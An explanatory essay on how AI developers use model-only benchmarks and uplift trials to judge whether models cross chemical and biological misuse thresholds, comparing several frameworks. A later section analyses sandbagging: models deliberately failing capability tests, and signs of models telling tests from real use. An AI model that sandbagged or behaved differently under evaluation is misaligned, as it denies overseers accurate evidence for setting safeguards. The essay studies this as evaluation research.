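# Inferring Human Uplift from Model-Only Tests in AI Misuse Thresholds

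## What misuse thresholds claim and what the tests measure

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks that describe how they will test new models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. The practice became common with the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. Two years later, in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) counted twelve developers with a published framework. Most of these frameworks rely on thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the developer commits to adding stronger safeguards, such as restricting a model to vetted customers or not releasing it.

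A misuse threshold concerns what someone might do with a model, such as a novice who wants to make a biological weapon, rather than what the model might do by itself. Developers usually frame these thresholds in terms of uplift, which is the change in what a given person or group can achieve with the model, compared with the tools they would otherwise use. Uplift therefore depends on both the person and the model. Yet most of developers' evidence comes from model-only tests, in which the model answers questions or does tasks without a human user.

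On 30 October 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, and classed it as "High" in biological and chemical capability. In OpenAI's framework, High means that the model can help a novice create a biological or chemical threat. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the results behind the classification included a score of 85.0% on a set of questions about biological risk, where OpenAI treats 80% as a sign of High capability. No novice took part in the test, and OpenAI cautioned that its tests measure particular capabilities and do not fully examine the capacity to cause biological harm. Inferring from the score that the model would help a novice requires assumptions about the model, the user, the task and the tools the user already had.

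### Four thresholds side by side

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 2026, sets CB-1 at AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. The policy's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. CB-1 covers known types of weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

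CB-2 applies to systems that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new types of weapon. Anthropic explains that a well-resourced team with such a model could take a novel agent from design to deployment, when it would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international programmes, and the specialists number roughly in the hundreds. The footnotes also specify that the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and that the weapons are ones that could match or exceed the consequences of COVID-19.

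OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the baseline for the assistance is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. This wording may change. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was redrafting the framework after concluding that a forthcoming model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattack. OpenAI still used the High and Critical levels when it classified GPT-Rosalind-6 that October.

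Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, has a "CBRN uplift" level (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) that concerns "low to medium resourced actors", as quoted by Zhang. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, summarised the level as it stood a few months earlier. Under their summary, a model reaches the level if it could meaningfully raise the abilities of relatively low-resourced actors with a moderate scientific background. They regarded the level as much the same as the corresponding thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI.

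| Threshold | Actor | Kind of help | Outcome | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Individuals or groups with basic technical training | Significant help | Making or obtaining a known weapon, and deploying it | Implied by "help"; no date or set of tools |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Substitution for a world-leading specialist | Designing and deploying a novel weapon | The same team with the best AI models of 2023 |
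| OpenAI, High | A "novice" with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Creating a known threat | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Meaningful uplift, in the summary by Ho and Berg | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm | Implied by "uplift" |

Neither "significantly" nor "meaningful" has a numerical definition, so two assessors who agreed on exactly how much a model helps could still disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

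The two thresholds also cover different outcomes. Anthropic's covers making a weapon and then deploying it, while OpenAI's covers only creating the threat, so a model that helped a novice produce a finished agent but not deploy it would meet OpenAI's definition and arguably not Anthropic's. OpenAI associates its High level with a risk of more likely and more frequent terror events by non-state actors, and it defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The increase in terror events is a forecast that OpenAI attaches to the threshold, and a model can meet the definition whether or not the forecast is right.

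The baseline is the easiest part of a threshold to overlook. If a novice's gain is measured from 2021, before ChatGPT, it includes everything that chatbots from any company have contributed since. The gain from one new release may be slight when compared with what the same novice could use today, including older models and models with downloadable weights. A fixed date is still useful because, if each model were compared only with its predecessor, many small improvements could add up to a large gain for novices without any single release crossing the threshold. But the gain since 2021 is now hard to measure, because the internet of 2021 no longer exists and today's search engines answer with AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper on trials with human participants, makes the broader criticism that many thresholds refer to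 increases in human capability without specifying whether the human in the comparison already has AI.

The choice of actor matters just as much, because uplift depends on who is using the model. Anthropic has changed the actor in its upper threshold more than once. In March 2025 it meant moderately resourced state programmes. By April 2026 its example was "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", as quoted by Zhang. A month later Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold again to track the threat model better, and the actor became the team that lacks a world-class specialist. Each of these groups starts with different knowledge and would gain something different from the same model.

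Other developers are often vaguer. Zhang extracted every description of an attacker from the twelve frameworks. Amazon's biological threshold refers to "a non-subject matter expert" and Microsoft's to actors of medium skill and to experts with doctorates, while Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker. The start-up Magic gave the most detailed description, though only for cyberattack: a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars' worth of computing. Zhang argues that a test can be realistic only relative to some actor, and proposes that developers fix six attributes before they test: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The proposal has some merit even for the better frameworks, because Google DeepMind's phrase is about resources and OpenAI's is about training. A rich amateur is a novice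 by OpenAI's definition but not obviously a low-resourced actor, and a graduate student with no money is low-resourced but not obviously a novice.

### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Fix a person or group, a task and a period of time. Let p₁ be the probability that they succeed with the model, and p₀ the probability that they succeed without it, using whatever else they would have used. Uplift can then mean a difference:

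uplift = P(success with model) − P(success without model) = p₁ − p₀

or it can mean a ratio:

uplift = P(success with model) ÷ P(success without model) = p₁ ÷ p₀

Ranking models by the ratio can give the opposite order from ranking them by the difference. Suppose one model raises somebody's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, and another raises somebody else's from 40% to 60%. By the ratio, the first model is more worrying, because it multiplies the chance by 5 and the second multiplies it by 1.5. By the difference, the second is more worrying, because it adds 20 percentage points and the first adds 0.4. The ratio divides by the baseline, so it can be very large when people could do almost nothing beforehand, even if they can still do very little afterwards.

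Whether the difference in success rates or their ratio matters more depends on the question. If the number of people who try stays the same, the number of additional successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the difference, so expected harm depends on the difference. The ratio is closer to what most people would understand by "significantly more likely", the phrase Anthropic uses to describe what safeguards ought to prevent. A report of uplift that gives only one of the two leaves the other undetermined. In a March 2026 trial that Zhang describes, novices with several AI models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with internet search, which could mean 8% accuracy compared with 2%, or 80% compared with 20%.

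A ratio also has a ceiling of 1 ÷ p₀, where p₀ is the baseline, because no probability exceeds 1. Ho and Berg noticed this problem in Anthropic's 2025 report on its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had run a text-based trial on the planning and acquisition of biological weapons, in which the internet baseline was 25%. It had set the level of "significant additional risk" at an uplift of five times, which would require a score of 125%. Ho and Berg allowed that this could make sense if the marking scale went above 100%, but Anthropic had not said what the scale was. It had also given a figure of 0.8 for "raw uplift", which they took to be the gain divided by the aided score, or (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁. If so, the two figures express the same requirement, because this formula equals 1 − p₀/p₁, and with a ratio of five that is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The scores were for written work, and a plan that earns half the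 marks does not necessarily have an even chance of succeeding.

People in the field use "uplift" more loosely than these formulas suggest. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* collects several conflicting meanings. The research institute RAND uses the word for any increase in human performance from access to AI. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, applies it to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI seldom uses the word, and has used it to mean the improvement from one version of a model to the next, which doesn't measure human performance.

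### What the tests consist of

Developers use four kinds of evidence: question sets, agentic tasks, red-teaming and uplift trials. Question sets are the cheapest. A program gives the model the questions, checks its answers against a key and calculates the percentage correct. Developers can then compare this score with those of earlier models and competitors' models. They repeatedly use three public sets in their reports on biology.

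The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, written by virologists with doctorates. A typical question describes a procedure that is going wrong, often with an image, and asks what would explain it. The designers aimed for questions whose answers are not on the internet and which require tacit knowledge, or know-how that is hard to put into words. In the format they recommend, the model must select all the correct statements from a list and no others. Guessing therefore succeeds much less often than on an ordinary multiple-choice test. With five statements, marking each at random gives a fully correct answer about once in 32 attempts. Specialists with internet access, answering questions in their own sub-fields, averaged 22.1%, which is used as the expert baseline. When Ho and Berg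 wrote in June 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o3, had reached 43.8%.

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, consists of more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on the work of a biology research assistant, such as searching the literature, reading figures, manipulating DNA sequences and planning procedures. Its designers wanted to measure usefulness in ordinary research, not danger. For one part, ProtocolQA, they introduced errors into published laboratory protocols and asked the model to find them. Ho and Berg doubt that these artificial errors resemble the ones people make, and they point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

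The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is closer to a textbook exam. Its biology section has 1,273 multiple-choice questions and its chemistry section has 408, all on knowledge that could be hazardous. The designers built it largely to help researchers make models "unlearn" such knowledge, which may be why Ho and Berg thought many of the questions were like quiz questions. They consider VCT substantially more informative about real biological risk than the other two tests, because only VCT aims to test the kind of practical know-how needed to produce a pathogen.

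In an agentic task, the model uses software tools to work through many steps instead of answering a question. OpenAI's example is testing whether a model can work directly with tools such as those for ordering materials over the internet. Unlike a single question, such a task can show whether a model can follow a long plan, but it still doesn't include a human user.

Red-teaming involves human experts, rather than the people the threshold describes, who probe the model and judge how much it could help an attacker. According to Zhang, the experts who examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 thought it multiplied a researcher's efforts but did not produce truly novel insights. These judgments depend on who the experts are and what resources they have. When the threshold is about novices, they also depend on how well the experts can imagine lacking their own knowledge, since a virologist can't set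 aside their training when asking a model for help.

In an uplift trial, researchers give the model to one group, withhold it from another, and compare the results. Both groups usually have internet access. Of the four kinds of evidence, only uplift trials estimate both p₁ and p₀.

Under OpenAI's framework, every covered model goes through "scalable evaluations", automated tests of "proxies that approximate whether a capability threshold has been crossed". OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance, and the 80% for GPT-Rosalind-6 was one of these. If an internal safety group wants more evidence, it can request "deep dives", which are more expensive and include red-teaming, laboratory studies and assessments by outside parties. Anthropic sets no indicative thresholds in its policy. It replaced prespecified tests with an argued case in October 2024, and says that it cannot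 yet be highly specific in advance about which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold.

In June 2025, Ho and Berg counted how many of each developer's biological tests were closed-ended, automatically graded benchmarks. They found four of ten (40%) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, two of four (50%) for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and four of five (80%) for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each percentage is based on a single report from one point in time and a small number of tests. The percentages also depend on how tests are counted. Ho and Berg treated the four parts of LAB-Bench that Anthropic used as one test, and counting them separately raises Anthropic's share to seven of thirteen (54%). Not all of the remaining tests provided evidence about people. Only three of Anthropic's ten tests were uplift trials or red-teaming, and none of OpenAI's four were.

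### From a score to catastrophic harm

Someone who argues from a model's score to a misuse threshold has to take five steps:

1. From the score to an underlying capability of the model.
2. From that capability to useful help for this particular user.
3. From useful help to success at the task.
4. From success to a gain over what existing tools already allow.
5. From that gain to catastrophic harm.

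A test score shows a model's capability only if the test draws out what the model can do and the questions sample the right thing. GPT-Rosalind-6 illustrates the first condition because it has the same weights as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, with no additional training. On the same questions about biological risk, with refusals earning no credit, Rosalind scored 78.3% and Astra 63.3%. The models differed in their readiness to answer, with Astra refusing 29.2% of the questions and Rosalind 9.4%. OpenAI compared a third figure, 85.0%, with its 80% mark. For that figure, it counted every refusal by Rosalind as a correct answer to estimate the capability that safety training may conceal. Infobae also reports that another of Astra's results was corrected from 61.6% to 59.2% because the original run had web search on, while the runs of the models in the comparison did not.

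These are questions of elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. OpenAI therefore treats any single result as a lower bound on what a model can do. A score can also overstate the capability if the model picked the right option by eliminating the wrong ones, or if the questions were in its training data. The second condition is construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what people take it to measure. A high score for finding planted errors in a published protocol is evidence that a model can find planted errors, but it doesn't necessarily show that the model can help rescue a failed experiment.

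Model-only tests also leave out the user. A test question includes the relevant details, selected by an expert, and the testers know the right answer. A novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it to the model, and tell good advice from bad, and the model has to respond well even when the question leaves out the crucial fact. The scoring rule also involves an assumption about the user. Zhang asks whether an attacker would be better represented by a rule that counts a problem as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, or any of a hundred, and treats the answer as depending on the attacker's time and money. It surely also depends on knowledge, since somebody must recognise the one good answer among a hundred. For GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI took the most frequent answer out of 32, a method that a user without expertise could at least imitate.

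A model's help leads to success only if nothing else stands in the way. A person may fully understand a procedure but lack the manual skill, equipment, materials or patience to carry it out. People dispute which of these obstacles is decisive for biological weapons. Ho and Berg report that sceptics stress hands-on skill and access to laboratories, while others reply that many people already have such access. Whoever is right, if the model removes an obstacle that was not the main one preventing success, the user's chance of success hardly changes, however much the model helps in that one respect.

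The threshold's comparison with existing tools depends on p₀, which describes a novice who has no model. VCT's baseline of 22.1% is the score of specialists, so a model that beats it knows more than they do about those questions, but the baseline doesn't measure how a novice would do. The design of a question set gives some indirect evidence about that. VCT aims for questions whose answers are not online. If it succeeds, a novice with a search engine should do badly on them, and a model's correct answers would be new to that novice. ProtocolQA's correct protocols are public, so a novice could presumably find them without a model.

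Finally, expected harm depends on how many people make an attempt and how much harm each success does, as well as on the chance of success. If N people make an attempt, each success does harm H on average, and the model raises the chance of success from p₀ to p₁, the additional expected harm is N × H × (p₁ − p₀). A model-only test measures neither N nor H, which depends on the agent, how the attacker uses it and how quickly the authorities respond. N may also rise, from N₀ to N₁, if the model's availability leads more people to try. The additional harm is then H × (N₁p₁ − N₀p₀), which can be positive even if the model doesn't change anyone's chance of success. OpenAI refers to the frequency of terror events as well as their likelihood, which could include this effect.

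The kinds of evidence enter the chain at different points. Question sets and agentic tasks start at the first step, the model's capability. Red-teamers start from the capability they have seen and judge what help the model would give and what a user could do with it. An uplift trial measures the help users receive, their success and their gain together, but only for the people who took part and the task they had. It doesn't establish whether that task resembles the real one, a question that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* would put under construct and external validity. Nor does it measure the last step, to catastrophic harm.

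### An invented example

Uplift can depend heavily on steps that a model's score leaves out, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose that a novice needs both knowledge and bench skill to succeed, that the two are independent, and that the novice has the bench skill with probability 0.05. If the model raises the probability of having the knowledge from 0.2 to 0.8, the probability of success rises from 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%, to 0.8 × 0.05, or 4%. But if the internet already gives the novice the knowledge with probability 0.7, the same model with the same score raises the probability of success only from 3.5% to 4%.

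| Invented case | Without model | With model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge 0.2 to 0.8, bench skill 0.05 | 1% | 4% | 3 points | 4 |
| Knowledge 0.7 to 0.8, bench skill 0.05 | 3.5% | 4% | 0.5 points | 1.14 |
| Knowledge 0.2 to 0.8, bench skill 0.5 | 10% | 40% | 30 points | 4 |
| Knowledge 0.2 to 0.8, model also raises bench skill from 0.05 to 0.1 | 1% | 8% | 7 points | 8 |
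| Trained team, knowledge 0.9 already, bench skill 0.6 | 54% | 54% | 0 | 1 |

If a thousand such novices tried, the model would add thirty successes in the first case and five in the second. Two people could agree completely about what information the model can provide and still disagree by a factor of six about its effect, because one thinks novices can learn much less from the internet than the other does.

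In the third case, bench skill is a factor in both p₁ and p₀, so it cancels from their ratio, which stays at 4 whatever the novice's skill. The difference between them, however, is ten times larger for novices with ten times the skill. A perfect test of knowledge might therefore be enough to estimate the ratio, but not the difference, provided that the model leaves bench skill unchanged. In the fourth case the model improves bench skill, perhaps by looking at photographs of an experiment and correcting the user's technique, and a test of knowledge then understates the ratio by half. Bench skill also limits how much a better score on such a test can raise the novice's chance of success. With bench skill at 0.05, a model that always supplied the necessary knowledge would bring that chance to 5%, only one point higher than with a model that supplies it four times in five.

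The trained team gains nothing because it already knows more than the model can provide. This would matter a good deal for CB-2, but not for CB-1 or OpenAI's High level, since neither is about such a team. A more relevant test for CB-2 would check whether the model has the expertise the team lacks.

These calculations assume that knowledge and skill are independent, which they probably are not, because people tend to acquire both from the same training. If the novices with bench skill in the first case are exactly those who would have had the knowledge anyway, 5% succeed with or without the model, and the uplift is zero. If the skilled novices are instead technicians who do not know what to make, and all of them learn it from the model, nobody succeeds without the model, 5% succeed with it, and the ratio has no finite value.

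## The case for testing the model alone

The case for model-only tests is that a developer can decide whether a model needs safeguards without knowing how much uplift it gives. Suppose a task requires knowledge that a novice lacks and could get only from the model. If the model fails a good test of that knowledge, it probably can't help the novice much, and the developer can release it without special safeguards. If it passes, it might help a great deal or hardly at all. The developer should then add safeguards without waiting for proof that it helps, because releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is a much worse mistake than adding them to a harmless one.

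This avoids most of the difficulty of getting from a score to catastrophic harm. Someone who claims that a model will add to the harm has to defend all five steps, but one failed step is enough to show that it won't. A low score, if accurate, shows that the model lacks the capability on which the other steps depend.

Anthropic describes some of its tests in these terms. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 includes a task in which the model must use a few measurements of RNA sequences to design better ones. Anthropic compares the results with those of 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, and calls success "necessary but not sufficient" for designing novel biological sequences. A year earlier, it used a set of questions on "creative biology" in the same way. It expected models that did poorly to be unable to help with creative weapons development,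 but could not say what score should count as a pass. Ho and Berg also take a poor score as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but consider a good score highly ambiguous.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that the tested skill is necessary for uplift. A model could fail to troubleshoot a virologist's experiment and still help a beginner plan the work or find the right paper. A failed test is reassuring only if it covers something any useful helper could do, which is a reason to make rule-out tests fairly easy.

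### How much a pass and a fail change the estimate

Some invented numbers show how unequal the two results can be. Suppose that, before testing, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model crosses the threshold. Of the models that cross it, 95% pass the test, and so do 60% of the models that don't. Out of a thousand such models, 200 cross the threshold, of which 190 pass and 10 fail. The other 800 divide into 480 that pass and 320 that fail. Then:

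P(crosses, given a pass) = 190 ÷ (190 + 480) ≈ 28%

P(crosses, given a fail) = 10 ÷ (10 + 320) ≈ 3%

Passing the test raises the estimated probability that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 28%, while failing lowers it to about 3%. The test is therefore bad at identifying dangerous models, since most models that pass are harmless, but good at clearing harmless ones.

Whether the developer should add safeguards also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If leaving out needed safeguards is twenty times as bad as adding unneeded ones, the developer should add safeguards whenever the chance of crossing is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. It would then add them to a model that passed (28%) but not to one that failed (3%). It would also add them to an untested model, whose chance is 20%, so the test changes the decision only when a model fails. If the ratio were three to one, the dividing line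 would be 25%, and a pass would change the decision.

Safeguards do block some legitimate research, and Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its new ones sometimes would. If safeguards had no drawbacks, there would be no reason to test whether a model needs them. Biologists can avoid some refusals by using GPT-Rosalind-6, but according to Infobae, an organisation that wants access must show that it has a legitimate mission in the life sciences, a credible use for the model, and control over who uses it.

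### When a fail is less reassuring

All this assumes that a model that could pass does pass. Suppose instead that poor prompts or a missing tool cause a quarter of the models that would have passed to fail. If this happens equally often on both sides of the threshold, a passing model is as likely as before to cross the threshold, but the chance that a failing model crosses it rises from 3% to about 12%. That is above the 5% line, so a fail would no longer justify going without safeguards.

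Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, could be a bigger problem because it may be most common among the most capable models. Suppose half of the models that cross the threshold and could pass the test fail it on purpose, and no other models do.

| Invented case | Pass rate above the threshold | Pass rate below it | Chance of crossing after a pass | Chance of crossing after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
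| Good elicitation | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| A quarter of would-be passes lost to poor elicitation | 71% | 45% | 28% | 12% |
| Half of would-be passes above the threshold lost to sandbagging | 47.5% | 60% | 17% | 25% |

In the last case, a model that fails the test is more likely to be dangerous than an untested one. With these pass rates, this happens once about 37% of the capable models underperform.

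Poor elicitation has already affected test results. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code. OpenAI reports that SecureBio tried it on ten questions from each of two unpublished biology tests. Around the time of testing, the agent stopped running long chains of searches, reasoning and code, and began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds. It scored lower than o3, an earlier model. SecureBio noticed the change in behaviour and had o3's results for comparison, but judged by its score alone, the agent would have seemed less capable than it was.

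Developers try to prevent such errors by giving models tools and several attempts, and by testing "helpful-only" versions, which they have not trained to refuse. But Anthropic found that the helpful-only versions of its Claude 4 models did worse on one of its virology tasks than the final versions with safety training. For Sonnet 5, it ran the automated tests on several versions of the model and reported the highest score for each test.

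Evidence about sandbagging is less direct. Sonnet 5's outputs mentioned the possibility of being in a test much more often than earlier models' outputs did, and its internal activity seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on its behaviour. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi notes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, showed more signs of such awareness than its predecessor and scored slightly lower on the tests for High biological capability. He worries about sandbagging there, but says his worry comes more from a general concern than from the scores. A slight fall has many possible causes, and a model that already counts as High gets the same safeguards whether or not it sandbagged. Sandbagging would matter much more on a test for the next level up, where a fail still lets the developer use fewer safeguards.

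The developer could also underperform by testing or reporting too little. Ho and Berg point out that companies have an incentive to do this because a dangerous result brings extra work and restrictions. They suggest that tests by outside bodies may deserve more trust.

### Cost, speed and repeatability

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends model-only tests mainly on the ground that even someone who would prefer trials with people has to decide what to do about a model due for release next week. The essay ranks evidence about AI and biological weapons in four tiers: theoretical arguments, tests of the model, uplift studies in real laboratories, and actual incidents. SecureBio accepts that uplift studies are far more convincing than tests of the model, and it accepts most of the usual criticisms of those tests, including that the link between scores and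 potential harm is "poorly understood". SecureBio has a stake in the question, because it wrote VCT and helped to write several of the other tests that developers use, but its argument is mainly about price and timing, which don't depend on who is making the argument.

SecureBio estimates that a new test costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and a fraction of that to run on each new model. An uplift study large enough to detect an effect costs millions. Researchers might repeat such a study once a year, but not for every release or even every generation of models. OpenAI published its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) on 30 October and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, and few laboratory trials could recruit their participants in those eighteen days.

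Because model-only tests are cheap to repeat, developers can also make comparisons that would be impractical with people. They can put the same questions to successive models, to competitors' models and to several versions of one model during training. When a test becomes too easy, they can run it alongside its replacement for a while to keep a continuous record. A trial with people usually measures one version. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4 with novices in 2025, it used an earlier and probably weaker version than the one it released.

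SecureBio compares model tests with cell experiments in drug development, which are less realistic than clinical trials but much cheaper, and help researchers decide which drugs are worth a trial. SecureBio acknowledges that the comparison is limited. A regulator can keep a drug off the market until the trial is finished, and wrongly rejecting a drug does limited harm. But if a developer waits for a trial before adding safeguards, people can use the unprotected model in the meantime. SecureBio concludes that decisions about biological risk will have to tolerate more uncertainty than decisions about drugs.

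SecureBio also warns that a human trial with too few participants, too little time or an unsuitable task can fail to detect uplift, and that readers may mistake the result for evidence of safety. So the realistic alternative to a model-only test is often a small trial of uncertain quality, which may not be better evidence. In the longer term, SecureBio hopes that a few good trials could show which test scores predict uplift.

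### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

The best-known decision of the "cannot rule out" kind came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which requires stronger safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic said its policy required ASL-3 if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. The second condition meant that Anthropic had to establish that a model was far enough below the threshold to release it without the stronger protections. It had judged that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was.

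Its results for Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 supported different conclusions. In the table's long-form virology tasks, a model must work through the design and laboratory procedures for acquiring a virus. The weapons questions cover knowledge that Anthropic considers sensitive.

| Model-only test | Anthropic's mark in May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
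| Long-form virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| VCT | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | As good as experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | Human level on all four | Three of four | Not reached |
| Evading checks on orders for synthetic DNA | Full success for at least one pathogen | Not reached | Not reached |

Opus 4 scored above the mark on one virology task and on VCT, and below it or in between on everything else. Experts from the consultancy Deloitte who probed the model found substantially greater risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. In a small trial of written plans, the uplift from Opus 4 was 2.53 times, just under the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, but too close for Anthropic to rule out the need for ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety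 Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the stronger protections, and might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary. Anthropic also wanted practice running the safeguards before a model definitely required them.

Sonnet 4 stayed under the weaker standard, although its scores in the table were not enough to clear it. Both of its virology scores were in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rule called for further evaluation, and it too was above the expert average on VCT. Part of the further evidence came from Deloitte's experts, who found it similar to Sonnet 3.7, and from novices, who gained less from Sonnet 4 than from Opus 4. Anthropic's precaution in 2025 therefore relied on model-only tests less than people generally believe.

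Ho and Berg thought the decision on Opus 4 was "largely justified" because the tests were too weak to rule out that a model could enable an amateur to make a biological weapon, which was enough under Anthropic's rule. They did not think the tests gave strong evidence that a model could do this.

Anthropic assessed Sonnet 5 in June 2026 using automated tests alone. It held no expert red-teaming sessions or uplift trials, on the grounds that more capable models already existed. For CB-1, Anthropic found the results "consistent with" significant uplift to people with basic training, and kept the safeguards it already applied to similar models. For CB-2, it judged Sonnet 5 comparable to Claude Opus 4.8, which it had already assessed, and repeated its earlier conclusion. Scores are well suited to this kind of comparison because they only need to show whether a new model is more capable than an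 old one, but the new conclusion can be no more reliable than the old assessment.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, two months after the release of Opus 4. It announced that it would treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it did not have "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the previous month, the company's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had said he expected some successors of o3 to reach the High level. His concern was that people might replicate threats that experts already understood.

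OpenAI explained that its previous models had been close to the High level, and it believed that several recent improvements, each minor on its own, could together take a model across. This reasoning fits a threshold that measures help relative to a fixed date, but OpenAI didn't identify any measurement at which the improvements would have added up to High.

Staff defended the choice in public, and Fortune (2025) quoted one who believed that releasing the system without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though OpenAI couldn't be sure that it would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, praised the decision as the kind of precaution that other developers should copy. OpenAI then reused its wording almost unchanged for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5.

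In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI still relied on cutoff scores for individual tests. GPT-Rosalind-6 exceeded the cutoffs for High capability on three of four tests, after OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, and the company kept the model's High classification. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI listed the tests for High biological capability separately from those for Critical and determined that both versions "meet" the High threshold, as thezvi quotes it. By OpenAI's definition, a model that meets this threshold would give a novice meaningful help. Model-only scores support that claim much less well than they support a decision to "treat" a model as High, which is a decision about safeguards that uncertainty can justify.

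As a precaution, Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below the critical capability level in its framework, so that a model can set off an alert while the company still believes the critical level is some way off. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning, had reached the alert threshold for CBRN uplift. The company added safeguards as a precaution and continued to assess whether the model had reached the critical level.

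Suppose the cut-off in the invented example is lowered, so that 99% of the models over the threshold pass and so do 75% of those under it. A model that fails then has a 1% chance of being over the threshold, instead of 3%. But only 202 of the thousand models fail, compared with 330 before, and more harmless models get safeguards they don't need.

### How developers set the cut-offs

By 2026 Anthropic was describing its virology benchmarks more modestly than it had in 2025, though the numbers were the same. In 2025 it called 80% on long-form virology tasks the point at which a result counted in favour of ASL-3, and it described 22.1% on VCT as a threshold. By 2026 it was using the term "notable capability", meaning a result that deserves attention, for scores above 80% on the long-form tasks and scores of at least 22.1%, the expert average, on VCT.

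The 0.80 cut-off is a share of the points on a marking scheme. Sonnet 5 scored 0.79 on the first virology task. Anthropic traced the shortfall partly to answers that left out small steps that the scheme credits. Outside databases had also limited the model's requests, so it could not complete three subtasks. Anthropic did not treat the result as meaningfully different from the 0.82 of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. That seems right, but it means Anthropic relied on its judgement rather than the cut-off.

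The VCT mark is based on human scores, so it depends on whose scores are used. OpenAI's results for ChatGPT agent show how much this choice matters. On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the agent scored below both the median of 19 scientists with doctorates (42%) and their consensus answers (54%). On multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, it scored above an expert at the 80th percentile (63%) but below the experts' consensus (80%). A developer would have recorded a pass on the second test if it compared the agent with a strong individual, but a fail if it compared the agent with a group of experts. Human scores also vary with the format of the test. OpenAI gives a human average of 40% on a set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio, almost double the expert average on VCT.

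### What beating experts implies about helping novices

Ho and Berg remain sceptical of inferring uplift from multiple-choice questions, but they think the fact that models beat experts on VCT lends "special credibility" to the claim that models could help amateurs. Questions that experts find hard are presumably harder for novices, so a model that answers them can offer a novice something useful.

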